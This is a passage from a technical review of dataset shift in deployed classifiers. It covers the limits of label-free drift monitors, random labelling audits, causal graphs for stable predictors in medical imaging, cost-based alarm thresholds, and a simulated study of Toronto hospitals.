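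This result applies to arbitrary classifiers. A team with one deployed model can make a weaker assumption, because two different relations between inputs and outcomes may give that model the same error, but the team still has to assume something about the outcomes. Reweighting the source errors assumes that the error rate at each input stays the same, and DIS² assumes that its critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Garg and colleagues, who introduced the ATC estimator in the same paper, acknowledge that it too must fail on some shifts.

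### Evidence from benchmarks and loans

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) includes a simulated stream, 4CR, in which only the relation between input and outcome changes. The three detectors that began with a label-free test found none of the changes, while three with access to every label found most of them.

The same happened with loan data in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Solozobov trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans from 2008 and monitored it on loans up to 2018, 1.37 million in all. Four measures tracked the model's scores, its input features, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcome, default or repayment, for 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013. This changed none of the four measures in any year. If the model had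 been wrong about 20% of loans, reversing a random quarter of the outcomes would have raised its error to 35%.

We learn nothing new about lending from the unchanged measures, because none of the four uses the outcomes. Solozobov presents the result as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitor. The original data better illustrate how little a lender can learn from such a monitor. Without any artificial change, all four measures were above their alarm thresholds every year from 2012, so the monitor could not have signalled a further deterioration either.

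Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, compared seven detectors on 11 real data streams. They state that such detectors can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of inputs the same, but they don't test this. Only one stream, of insect recordings, had known change points that allowed detection to be measured directly. D3, the detector with the best overall score, missed 60% of the changes there. It scored well because it went about 20,700 cases between false alarms, compared with about 4,900 for the runner-up, BNDM, which missed no changes. BNDM detected every change from the inputs alone, so the inputs probably did change each time, and D3's misses probably come from its design rather than from this limit.

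On the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues could judge the detectors only by the predictive performance of a classifier that they retrained after each alarm. Frequent alarms often improve a detector's score on that measure. In many real streams, nobody knows when the changes occurred or what kind they were, so we can't tell from the benchmark how often harmful concept shift happens without changing the inputs.

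### How often natural shifts change the outcome relation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied tabular data from the US census, taxi trips and road accidents. They used Cai and colleagues' decomposition to break down the drop in accuracy for 169 pairs of source and target data, each with a drop of more than 8 percentage points. In most pairs, the main cause was a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, though the paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 87% in another. The table shows six of their examples.

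| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy loss (points) | Share due to changed outcome relation |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi trips: New York to Bogotá** | 16.1 | 100% |
| **Income: California to Puerto Rico** | 10.3 | 89% |
| **Moving home: Mississippi to Hawaii** | 8.3 | 82% |
| **Public health insurance: Nebraska to Louisiana** | 16.5 | 62% |
| **Road accidents: California to Oregon** | 21.6 | 60% |
| **Public health insurance: 2010 to 2017** | 6.4 | 13% |

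This is a serious problem for methods that assume covariate shift. For the income model in Puerto Rico, such a method could account for only about 1 of the 10 points lost.

The finding applies less directly to a model that stays in one place, because nearly all the shifts studied are between places. In the one shift over time, the changed relation between inputs and labels caused only 13% of the loss. The inputs usually differ between places too, so an input monitor might well have raised an alarm in many of these cases. The study therefore shows that concept shift often causes the harm, but not how often an input monitor would miss it.

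Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason outcomes change among cases with the same recorded inputs. Suppose a hospital doesn't record whether patients smoke. Among patients with the same recorded data, 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers die. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 60%, the death rate for these patients rises from 8% to 14%, although nothing in their records has changed. If the hospital had recorded smoking, the same change would be an ordinary covariate shift, which a monitor could detect.

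Images usually contain most of the information that determines their labels, so this problem should be rarer in image data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* reports the same contrast between tables and images after analyzing 7,650 pairs of tabular datasets. But Liu and colleagues also used its three census tasks, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Treatments, coding rules, equipment and fraud

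A new treatment can make a medical model less accurate without changing its inputs. Suppose a model predicts death for every patient in a group, and 70% of them die. If the treatment lowers that share to 30%, the model's error rate in the group rises from 30% to 70%, even though patients arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before.

A revised coding rule works like the new grading scale in the earlier examples. If a hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis, some patients who would have counted as negative now count as positive. Whether the model has become worse depends on which definition its users need.

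Changes to equipment can also alter what a measurement means. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts congestion in a telecommunications network, partly from the delay and stability of its traffic. Router upgrades changed how these two measurements related to congestion without changing the distribution of the inputs.

Fraudsters adapt by making their payments look like everyone else's. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and all the fraudsters change their methods at once. If honest customers behave as before, the distribution of payments moves by at most 0.2 percentage points in total variation. With a million payments in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is 0.19 percentage points, so even the largest possible change in a feature would barely exceed it. Yet the share of fraud the model catches could fall from 80% to 20%.

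Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models might expose fraud that leaves the inputs unchanged. This could work if developers keep retraining one of the models on recently confirmed fraud. If the models stay fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it can't reveal this kind of fraud.

### Labelling a random sample

The direct remedy is an audit, in which people find the true outcomes for a random sample of recent cases. If every case is equally likely to be selected, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the current error rate, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

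To detect a rise in error from p to q in a single test at the 5% level with 80% power, an audit needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

labelled cases. This assumes that the team already knows p accurately from the source data.

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 20% | 70 |
| **10%** | 15% | 250 |
| **10%** | 12% | 1,470 |
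| **10%** | 11% | 5,730 |
| **1%** | 2% | 790 |

The number of labels an audit needs hardly depends on how many cases the model handles. About 250 are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, whether the model makes ten thousand predictions a month or ten million. The audit raises an alarm if the error rate in the sample exceeds about 13%.

These figures are for detecting any increase. With a tolerance of 5 points, an error of 15% would still be acceptable, and detecting a rise to 20% would take about 340 labels. Repeated audits also need a stricter test. Dividing the 5% significance level among twelve monthly audits raises the requirement from 250 to about 480 labels a month. Prediction-powered monitoring can somewhat reduce the number of labels needed.

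A random sample can still miss harm to a small group. If a group makes up 10% of patients, its error has to rise from 10% to 60% before the overall error rises by 5 points, and a sample of 250 includes only about 25 of its members. A hospital concerned about this group should label extra cases from it, then weight the results by each group's current share of patients.

Changes in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. In the fraud example, missed frauds rise from 0.04% to 0.16% of all payments. A random sample of 250 payments would usually contain no fraud, and detecting the rise would take more than 3,000 labels. This is one reason teams prefer to choose which cases to label.

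### The risk of looking in the wrong place

Yu and colleagues request labels only after a label-free test raises an alarm. One version of their method tracks the classifier's average uncertainty. When uncertainty rises, the method requests labels for cases on both sides of the suspected change and trains a new classifier on those from one side. It confirms the change if this classifier does much worse on the other side than it would if the cases were randomly shuffled. On seven simulated streams in which the inputs changed, this version needed labels for 13% to 35% of the cases and often detected changes as well as methods that had every label.

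As with MD3, however, the method never requests labels for a shift that its label-free test doesn't detect. It requested no labels on the 4CR stream.

CDSeer, the method of Pham and colleagues, avoids this problem by requesting labels regularly:

1. It groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs.
2. An expert labels one case from each cluster, for a total of less than 1% of the data.
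3. An algorithm spreads the most recent labels to nearby unlabelled cases.
4. A second model, the inspector, trains on the result. A sequential test raises an alarm if the inspector and the deployed model disagree more often than before.

On three streams in which the inputs stay the same, including the router data, CDSeer used labels for only 0.6% of the cases and found 80% to 100% of the concept shifts. Between 29% and 52% of its alarms were false. A test that used every label raised no false alarms on these streams, but it found only half of the shifts on two of them.

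CDSeer assumes that cases in the same cluster have the same outcome. If a new treatment changes the outcome for a tenth of a cluster, one label from that cluster has a 90% chance of missing the change. If the label does come from a changed case, the algorithm may spread the new outcome to patients whose outcomes haven't changed. Experts may also replace a selected case with one from the same cluster that is easier to label, but the harder cases may be the ones where the outcome has changed.

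Other methods label the cases about which the model is least confident. Suppose these make up 10% of all cases, and a concept shift reverses the outcomes of another 5% about which the model was confident and right. The overall error rises by 5 points, but labelling thousands of uncertain cases would reveal none of the increase. Pham and colleagues observed that the existing method ECHO requested labels for only 0.03% of one simulated stream, because few cases had low confidence. ECHO found half of the concept shifts in that stream, but the test that used every label did no better.

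A safer design gives every case some chance of selection and divides each labelled case's loss by that chance. Suppose a team can label 250 of 10,000 cases, and it randomly picks 125 of the 1,000 uncertain cases and 125 of the 9,000 others. Each error found in the uncertain group then counts as 8 errors, and each error found in the other group counts as 72. The estimate is unbiased, and the team can still concentrate its labelling on the cases where it expects most of the errors.

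### When predictions change the outcomes

Even labels for every case can mislead if people act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to die. Without extra care, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would die, so the model would make 60 errors (6%). If doctors give the flagged patients extra care and save 30 of the 60, those 30 count as wrong predictions, and the measured error rises to 9%. An auditor would report a harmful shift, although the error rose only because doctors used the predictions to save patients.

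The opposite effect is more dangerous. If doctors instead take a flag as a sign that treatment is futile, some patients who would have survived may die. If 20 flagged patients die this way, the measured error falls to 4%, and the model appears to have improved because its predictions caused deaths.

One solution is to hide the predictions for a random group of patients and measure the model's error only in that group. This is easy in a trial period before doctors see any predictions. Afterwards it means withholding warnings that might save lives, which a hospital could justify only if the benefit of the warnings is still uncertain.

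In other settings, the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome, as when a lender rejects an applicant. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a formula for the target risk when outcomes are available only for selected cases and the population has also shifted. The formula corrects for the selection and averages the model's expected loss over the target inputs. But it assumes covariate shift, which can't be directly tested with the available data, so it can't reveal a change in how likely rejected applicants would have been to repay. To find that out, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, and accept the losses.

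## Can harmful shifts be foreseen from how the data arise?

Before deployment, developers often know much about what could change. Another hospital may use different scanners, or doctors may start to order a blood test more often. A causal graph helps developers work out which of these changes would break the relation the model has learned between inputs and outcome.

### How to read a causal graph

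A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the distribution of B, with everything else held constant. Leaving out the arrow means assuming that A has no direct effect on B. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable's mechanism is the distribution of its values given its direct causes. One mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

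Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. Castro and colleagues explain three patterns that decide whether a path is open:

- A chain, such as smoking → lung cancer → chest pain, is open. It closes once we know the middle variable.
- A common cause, such as yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer, also gives an open path, which closes once we know the cause.
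- A common effect, such as pneumonia → cough ← asthma, gives a closed path, which opens once we know the effect. If a patient with a cough turns out not to have asthma, pneumonia becomes more likely.

A selection diagram adds markers to a causal graph, each with an arrow to a variable whose mechanism may differ between sites or times. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) calls a predictor stable if it does not depend on any marker. For an ordinary model, this means no open path connects a marker to the outcome once we know the model's inputs.

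### A pneumonia classifier at two hospitals

Suppose developers train a classifier to find pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals of equal size. The graph has two branches:

hospital → scanner → image

hospital → age → pneumonia → image

Half of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones have pneumonia. Older patients make up 90% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, so 45.5% of patients have pneumonia at A and 9.5% at B. A cloudy patch appears in the images of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Each hospital's scanner leaves a recognizable mark in the corner of each image.

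The most accurate classifier that receives only the image uses this mark. On images from A's scanner, it predicts pneumonia if there is a cloudy patch. On images from B's scanner, it never predicts pneumonia, because the probability of pneumonia is only 46% even with a patch. Its error rate is 14.6% at A, 9.5% at B and 12.0% overall.

If hospital A then buys the type of scanner used at B, the classifier misses every case of pneumonia there, and its error rises to 45.5% although the patients are the same. The open path is

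marker → scanner ← hospital → age → pneumonia

The scanner is a common effect of the marker and the hospital, and the image reveals which scanner took it. Adding age as an input closes the path. The best classifier then relies on the cloudy patch for older patients and predicts no pneumonia for younger ones, whichever scanner took the image. Its error at A is 14% before and after the change.

The table shows whether the learned relation survives each of four changes.

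| Change | Marker points to | Image only | Image and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A hospital switches to the other's scanner** | Scanner | Breaks | Stays intact |
| **Doctors refer more older patients** | Age | Breaks | Stays intact |
| **Pneumonia becomes more common at every age** | Pneumonia | Breaks | Breaks |
| **Technicians recalibrate a scanner** | Image | Breaks | Breaks |

In the third row, the marker points directly to the outcome, so no input can close the path. In the last row, the path is marker → image ← pneumonia, which is open because the model always receives the image. A referral policy based on pneumonia symptoms instead of age would change how common the disease is within each age group, so it would belong in the third row.

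Risk can change even when the relation stays intact. If older patients come to make up 90% of the patients at hospital B, the error there of the classifier that uses age rises from 6% to 14%, because older patients are harder to classify. That 8-point rise is harmful for a user who tolerates at most 5 points. The relation is also of little use for a scanner whose images never appeared in the source data.

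### Five kinds of shift in medical images

Castro and colleagues use causal graphs to classify shifts in medical imaging. They first ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Digitally editing a scan would change the tumour outline that a radiologist draws on it, so the image causes that label. The edit would not change a biopsy result, which stands for the disease that caused the image. They also distinguish the patient's true anatomy from the image of it.

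| Kind of shift | Causal direction | What changes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population** | Image → label | Patients' anatomy, for example through age | Often none; reweight the training data if the model is too simple |
| **Annotation** | Image → label | How people label a given image | Recalibrate the labels or label again |
| **Prevalence** | Label → image | How common the disease is | Reweight by class frequency |
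| **Manifestation** | Label → image | How the disease appears in the body | None without strong assumptions |
| **Acquisition** | Either | How the scanner depicts the anatomy | Standardize or adapt the images |

Castro and colleagues' taxonomy needs only documentation of how people collected, selected and labelled the data. It does not estimate any quantity, and they did not test it in an experiment. It is useful for choosing the right remedy. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so investigators reweight the data, which hardly helps. The model fails because the second hospital's monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

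### Predictors designed to be stable

A well-known model of deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital often sent them directly to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have treated these patients as low-risk. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) trace the error to the arrow from asthma to intensive care in a causal graph, which depends on admission policy. They prove that a relation is stable if the outcome's mechanism stays the same and no open path from the inputs to the outcome contains an arrow that may change.

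The simplest way to achieve this is to drop inputs, but that can also discard useful information. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, asked whether a model could remove the influence of unstable paths and keep that of stable ones. The later "graph surgery" method of Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria does this by computing what the data would look like if someone had set the unstable variable directly. If age is missing from the records in the pneumonia example, the method predicts from

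P(pneumonia) × P(image | pneumonia, scanner)

rescaled so that the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. The scanner still helps to interpret the image but is no longer a clue to how common pneumonia is. The resulting classifier relies on the cloudy patch at both hospitals. Its overall error is 12.8%, compared with 12.0% for the original, but at hospital A it stays at 14.6% after the scanner changes, instead of rising to 45.5%. It would still be vulnerable to a new referral policy, which changes the first factor.

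Graph surgery needs labelled source data and a selection diagram, but no target data. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria tested it by using the weather to predict hourly bike rentals in a season left out of training, and they had to guess the diagram. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests and the highest in two. Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts of limited size, was best or tied for best in the other five.

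Using only stable variables can also reduce accuracy. On the same bike data, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria compared a model that used all the weather variables with one that used only humidity and wind speed, which a search had identified as stable. In new seasons, the stable model's mean squared error averaged 58, compared with 51 for the full model, but its errors spanned a range of 35, compared with 105 for the full model. The stable model therefore suits a user who mainly fears the worst case. The search used data from all four seasons, and a team preparing for an unknown site would not have the equivalent data.

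### How much damage could a change do?

A graph shows which changes could break a relation, but not how much the risk would rise. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives a way to estimate this from labelled source data alone. The user chooses variables whose distribution must stay fixed, such as age and disease, and a variable whose mechanism may change, such as whether doctors order a test. The method then estimates the highest average loss in any subsample of a given size in which the fixed variables keep their distribution.

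In the earlier example, three patient groups have error rates of 5%, 5% and 30%, and the third makes up 10% of patients. If the group shares may change freely, the worst half of the patients includes all of group 3, which makes up 20% of that half, so the risk is 10%. The worst tenth consists only of group 3, so the risk is 30%.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria applied the method to a sepsis model from a hospital where doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. The worst-case subsample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the first hospital's patients, and the model was about as accurate on that subsample as it was at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the close match is partly luck because a worst-case estimate only has to be at least as bad as the real result.

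Worst-case subsamples can be unrealistic. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, simulated a laboratory test for which every worst-case subsample below 27% of the patients implied the same absurd policy, in which doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones. Their own method lets the user limit how far each mechanism can move, and then looks for the highest risk within those limits. For a yes-or-no variable W, a shift of δ adds δ to the log-odds of W. If δ is small,

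risk after the shift ≈ current risk + δ·c₁ + ½·δ²·c₂

Here c₁ is the average covariance between the loss and W among cases with the same direct causes of W, and c₂ is the same average for the loss and the squared deviation of W from its expected value. Both are calculated from labelled source data that record W and its direct causes.

If W is membership of group 3, c₁ is 0.0225 and c₂ is 0.018. Raising the group's share from 10% to 20% corresponds to δ = 0.81, and the formula then gives a risk of 9.9%, close to the true 10%. Raising the share to 86% corresponds to δ = 4, and the formula then gives 31%, which is impossible because no group has an error rate above 30%.

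Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, allowing 31 probabilities to shift, such as how often older women are bald. The method found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A search that reweighted the data directly found average drops of 2.2 points and took about 200 times as long. When the shifts were allowed to be up to four times as large, the average drop was 23 points. The method can't model a change in how images look when all the recorded attributes stay the same, so it would not cover a recalibrated scanner. Thams and colleagues warn that the estimated worst case is too optimistic if the user leaves out an important change.

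### Attributing a drop in performance

Causal graphs can also help explain a drop in performance after it happens. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop among the mechanisms that changed. For each set of mechanisms, they reweight the source data to estimate what the loss would be if only those mechanisms had changed. They then use these estimates to compute each mechanism's Shapley value, which is its share of the drop.

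In the three-group example, the rise in group 1's error rate alone adds 5 points to the risk. The larger shift in the patient mix alone adds nothing, and the two changes together add 2 points. Averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which they can be applied attributes +3.5 points to the error rate and −1.5 to the mix.

The method needs labelled data from both settings, a known graph and records of every variable in it. The reweighting also cannot be done if some values occur only in the target data. In one test, a model trained on intensive care patients in the Midwestern United States was applied to patients from the South. The researchers had removed many older patients from the source data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in the Brier score to age. Adding older source patients and retraining reduced the increase by 36.6%. The test shows that the method can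 find a cause the researchers introduced, but not that its other attributions were right.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. It measured the drop in performance by the Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap. For shifts between annotators, labelling accounted for 7.4 points on average and the scans for 1.6. For shifts between hospitals, the scans accounted for 6.5 points and labelling for 2.6. The averages fit what was expected, but their standard deviations (6 to 9 points) were larger than the averages. The data came from only 53 patients, and the true contributions were unknown.

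*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that does not need a detailed graph. SHIFT first tests whether the model's loss has risen by more than a set tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in how the outcome relates to them. If so, it looks for a few variables that could explain the rise. It can find a subgroup problem that a small fall in overall accuracy, such as from 85% to 83%, would hide. But SHIFT flags every candidate explanation that the data fail to rule out, so with little data it may flag many variables that had no part in the rise.

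### When the graph is wrong

Data alone usually can't establish whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Zhang, Singh and colleagues give an example in which the loss of accuracy is the same either way, but should be attributed entirely to X if X causes Y and entirely to Y if Y causes X. With the wrong causal graph, their method divides the change between mechanisms even if only one of them changed.

Unmeasured causes are a more common problem. Suppose hospital A also receives patients with weaker immune systems, but nobody records their immune status. This adds the path scanner ← hospital → immunity → pneumonia, which age does not close, so the classifier can again use the scanner as a clue. Changes in recording practice are also easy to leave out. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes how changing what staff record, and when, can alter both the observed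 inputs and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients stay the same. Butler and colleagues add that some organizational and cultural changes may be impossible to model formally.

Developers can check some of a graph's assumptions with source data. If the pneumonia graph is right, the disease should be equally common among patients of the same age at both hospitals. If 60% of older patients have it at A and 40% at B, the graph is missing a path. Passing this check supports the graph for the two hospitals but does not show which mechanisms will change at a third.

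### Choosing what to monitor

A causal analysis can turn the tolerance for errors into a limit on one input. The classifier that uses image and age has an error rate of 15% for older patients and 5% for younger ones. At hospital B, where the risk is 6% and the tolerance is 5 points, the shift becomes harmful when more than 60% of patients are older. The monitor can ignore changes in the share of older patients below that limit, as long as the other mechanisms stay the same.

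The graph also shows which combinations of variables to compare. Suppose the two hospitals exchange patient populations but keep their scanners. The image-only classifier's error rises from 12.0% to 28.2%, while the overall shares of older patients, cloudy patches and each scanner stay the same. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls such a change in the outcome rates of different data sources "provenance shift". Testing each feature separately would miss it, but testing how often cloudy patches appear on each scanner would find it easily, because the rate falls from 42% to 17% at A and rises by the same amount at B.

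An increase in cloudy patches among patients of the same age could mean that pneumonia has become more common or that the scanner was recalibrated. Technicians can tell these apart by regularly scanning a test object whose appearance should not change. A change in the definition of pneumonia won't be visible in either the patients' images or the test scans, so the hospital should plan to label a random sample of images whenever a new guideline takes effect.

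Software records can also show which mechanism has changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes how to trace a change in one variable back through the graph to its source, but this does not show whether the change harms the model. Leest and colleagues' counterfactual model testing estimates how changes affect performance by reproducing them on reference data. It distinguishes changes in the population from changes in how a system produces the model's inputs, and builds on the records that data-processing tools already keep. For example, if an update changes the unit of a blood test, a team could apply the same change to old labelled cases and measure the new error rate before new outcomes arrive.

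## How should an alarm lead to a decision?

After an alarm, someone has to decide whether to investigate the model, restrict its use or leave it alone. That decision depends on how likely the alarm is to be right, and neither the test's power nor its false alarm rate is enough on its own to determine that.

### The share of alarms that are right

Suppose a hospital checks its model 100 times, and a harmful shift is present at 5 of these checks. With a power of 0.8, the monitor detects 4 of the 5. If it also raises an alarm at 10% of the other 95 checks, it adds 9.5 needless alarms, and only 4 of 13.5 alarms (30%) are right. In general,

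share of alarms that are right = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × a)

where π is the share of checks with a harmful shift and a is the alarm rate at all other checks.

| Alarm rate at the other checks | Needless alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.95 | 81% |
| **5%** | 4.75 | 46% |
| **10%** | 9.5 | 30% |
| **50%** | 47.5 | 8% |

The rate a averages the false alarm rate and the benign-shift alarm rate, so it can be high even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 50 of the 95 other checks involve unchanged data and 45 involve a benign shift. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% and a benign-shift alarm rate of 50% (roughly CALD's rate) raises 25 needless alarms, and only 14% of its alarms are correct.

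At the rates in the last row of the table, weekly checks would give staff an alarm about every two weeks but a real problem only about every six months. Staff who find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve may stop looking carefully. If they dismiss half the alarms unread, the effective power falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Setting the tolerance and the threshold from costs

The tolerance should be the rise in error rate above which repairing the model costs less than living with the extra errors. Suppose a hospital will use its model on 20,000 patients before the next scheduled update, a wrong prediction costs $100 on average, and a repair costs $100,000. The extra errors cost as much as the repair if the error rate rises by 100,000 / (20,000 × 100), or 5 percentage points. A rise of 10 points would cost $200,000, so missing it would cost the hospital $100,000 more than the repair.

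The alarm threshold depends on the cost of missing a harmful shift, the cost of a review, and how often harmful shifts occur. In this example, a review costs $5,000, enough to label about 340 records at $15 each. The table compares a strict threshold, which catches 80% of harmful shifts and raises an alarm at 10% of the other checks, with a loose one, which catches 95% and raises an alarm at 50%. The comparison assumes that a review always reaches the right answer and that the hospital gets only one chance to catch each shift. It leaves out repair costs because they are already subtracted from the cost of a miss.

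| Policy over 100 checks | Reviews | Missed shifts | Cost if a miss costs $100,000 | Cost if a miss costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitoring** | 0 | 5 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| **Strict threshold** | 13.5 | 1 | $167,500 | $567,500 |
| **Loose threshold** | 52.25 | 0.25 | $286,250 | $386,250 |
| **Review at every check** | 100 | 0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The strict threshold is cheaper until a miss costs about 52 times as much as a review. If a miss costs $500,000, the strict threshold costs more than having no monitor and reviewing the model at every check.

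A review is worth its cost if the probability that the alarm is right exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, a ratio of 5% in the cheaper case. About 9% of the alarms at the loose threshold are right, so reviewing them all is better than ignoring them all. But of the 38.75 alarms that the loose threshold adds to the strict one, only 0.75, or 2%, are right, so these extra alarms are not worth reviewing.

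The tolerance and the threshold usually change together. If a wrong prediction costs $300 instead of $100, missing the 10-point rise costs $500,000, which favours the loose threshold. The tolerance also falls to 1.7 points, so more shifts count as harmful.

If the monitor misses a lasting shift, it may still detect it at the next check, so a miss may only delay detection, which favours the strict threshold. The harm of a missed diagnosis is harder to quantify, but choosing a threshold requires only the ratio of that harm to the harm of a needless review. A hospital can estimate this by asking its clinicians how many needless reviews they would accept to avoid one missed deterioration.

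### A staged response

A team can afford a loose alarm if the next step is cheap and filters out most of the needless ones. This suggests four stages:

1. A label-free monitor checks every batch of inputs.
2. After an alarm, people find the true outcomes for a small random sample of recent cases.
3. The team tests whether the risk exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance.
4. If it does, the team looks for the cause and repairs the model.

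With the loose threshold, stage 1 raises 52.25 alarms, of which 4.75 are right. As in the earlier audit example, about 340 labels give the stage 3 test 80% power to detect a rise in error from 10% to 20% at the 5% significance level. The test confirms 3.8 of the right alarms and at most 2.4 of the others, so at least 61% of the confirmed alarms are right. Overall power drops to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, because a shift has to pass both stages.

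A test may fail to confirm an alarm because it has too few labels. If the confidence interval for the risk includes the limit, the team should label more cases. If the shift is clearly benign, the team can add the new cases to the monitor's reference data so that the same change doesn't keep triggering alarms. It should still compare the risk with the original source risk, since three accepted rises of 4 points each add up to 12 points.

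Outcomes may arrive too late for this sequence to prevent harm. In fraud detection they take 30 to 180 days, according to Solozobov, who proposes precautions that grow with the severity of the alarm: more manual review, a more cautious decision rule, a review by a committee, and finally a return to an earlier version of the model. Severity depends on how many label-free measures exceed their thresholds. On the Lending Club data, all four measures stayed above their thresholds from 2012 on, so the scheme would have remained at its highest level for years. The harm a wrong decision would do, combined with whatever outcomes have already arrived, is a better guide to which precautions to take.

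Someone also needs the authority to act. In a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US health care safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has it before they introduce a device. The article distinguishes the authority to override a device immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again.

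Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the right repair depends on the cause of the shift. If a scanner is out of adjustment, retraining on its images adapts the model to the fault, and the model may fail again once technicians fix the scanner.

### Why random labelling must continue without an alarm

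A team that labels cases only after an alarm will miss whatever the label-free monitor misses. Suppose two of five harmful shifts change the outcomes but not the inputs. If the monitor detects each of the other three with probability 0.95 and has a false alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm for an average of 2.95 of the five.

Regular audits of a random sample limit how long such a shift can last. With an audit every three months and a power of 80%, a shift that begins at a random time goes undetected for an average of 2.25 months, plus the time it takes for outcomes to arrive. The 2.25 months consist of 1.5 months until the next audit and 0.75 months because some audits miss the shift. This assumes that each audit samples only the latest cases.

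Labels from periods without an alarm are also the only way to measure the monitor's power, the share of harmful shifts it detects. Labels collected after alarms show how many alarms were needless, but not how many harmful shifts the monitor missed. Without knowing how many it missed, the hospital can't tell how common harmful shifts are either, and has to base its cost comparison on guesses.

### Alarms and retraining in Toronto hospitals

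Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, combined label-free alarms with retraining in a simulation on past hospital records. The records cover 143,049 patients admitted to internal medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The records come from GEMINI, which also supplied the data for D3M's hospital experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

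The detector feeds source and target patients through a classifier trained on source data, then uses MMD to compare the two sets of outputs. In the simulated deployment, it ran every day on patients from the latest 14 days. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination because it best detected added noise and swapped features, a criterion that favors sensitivity to any change. The detector never measures errors, and a harmless change in the death rate could trigger it.

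It detected shifts in several comparisons:

- patients under 65, with larger shifts for younger groups
- patients from nursing homes or acute care institutions
- a move from community to academic hospitals, but not the reverse
- one hospital where the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests fell
- April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, although the pandemic period as a whole showed no shift

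It found no shift between men and women, or after two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test.

Subasri and colleagues then used the true outcomes to check for harm. The shifts lowered the AUROC, a related measure, or both. After the changes in blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. These drops are good evidence that the detector can find harmful shifts. But the main results don't include an alarm rate for benign shifts, and the troponin upgrade can't substitute for one, since the detector may have raised no alarm only because the model's outputs hardly changed.

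Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. They reported that its AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. The size of that gain is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, hardly better than guessing, yet they reported scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model in five diagnostic groups. They also appear to have tuned the update settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the gain.

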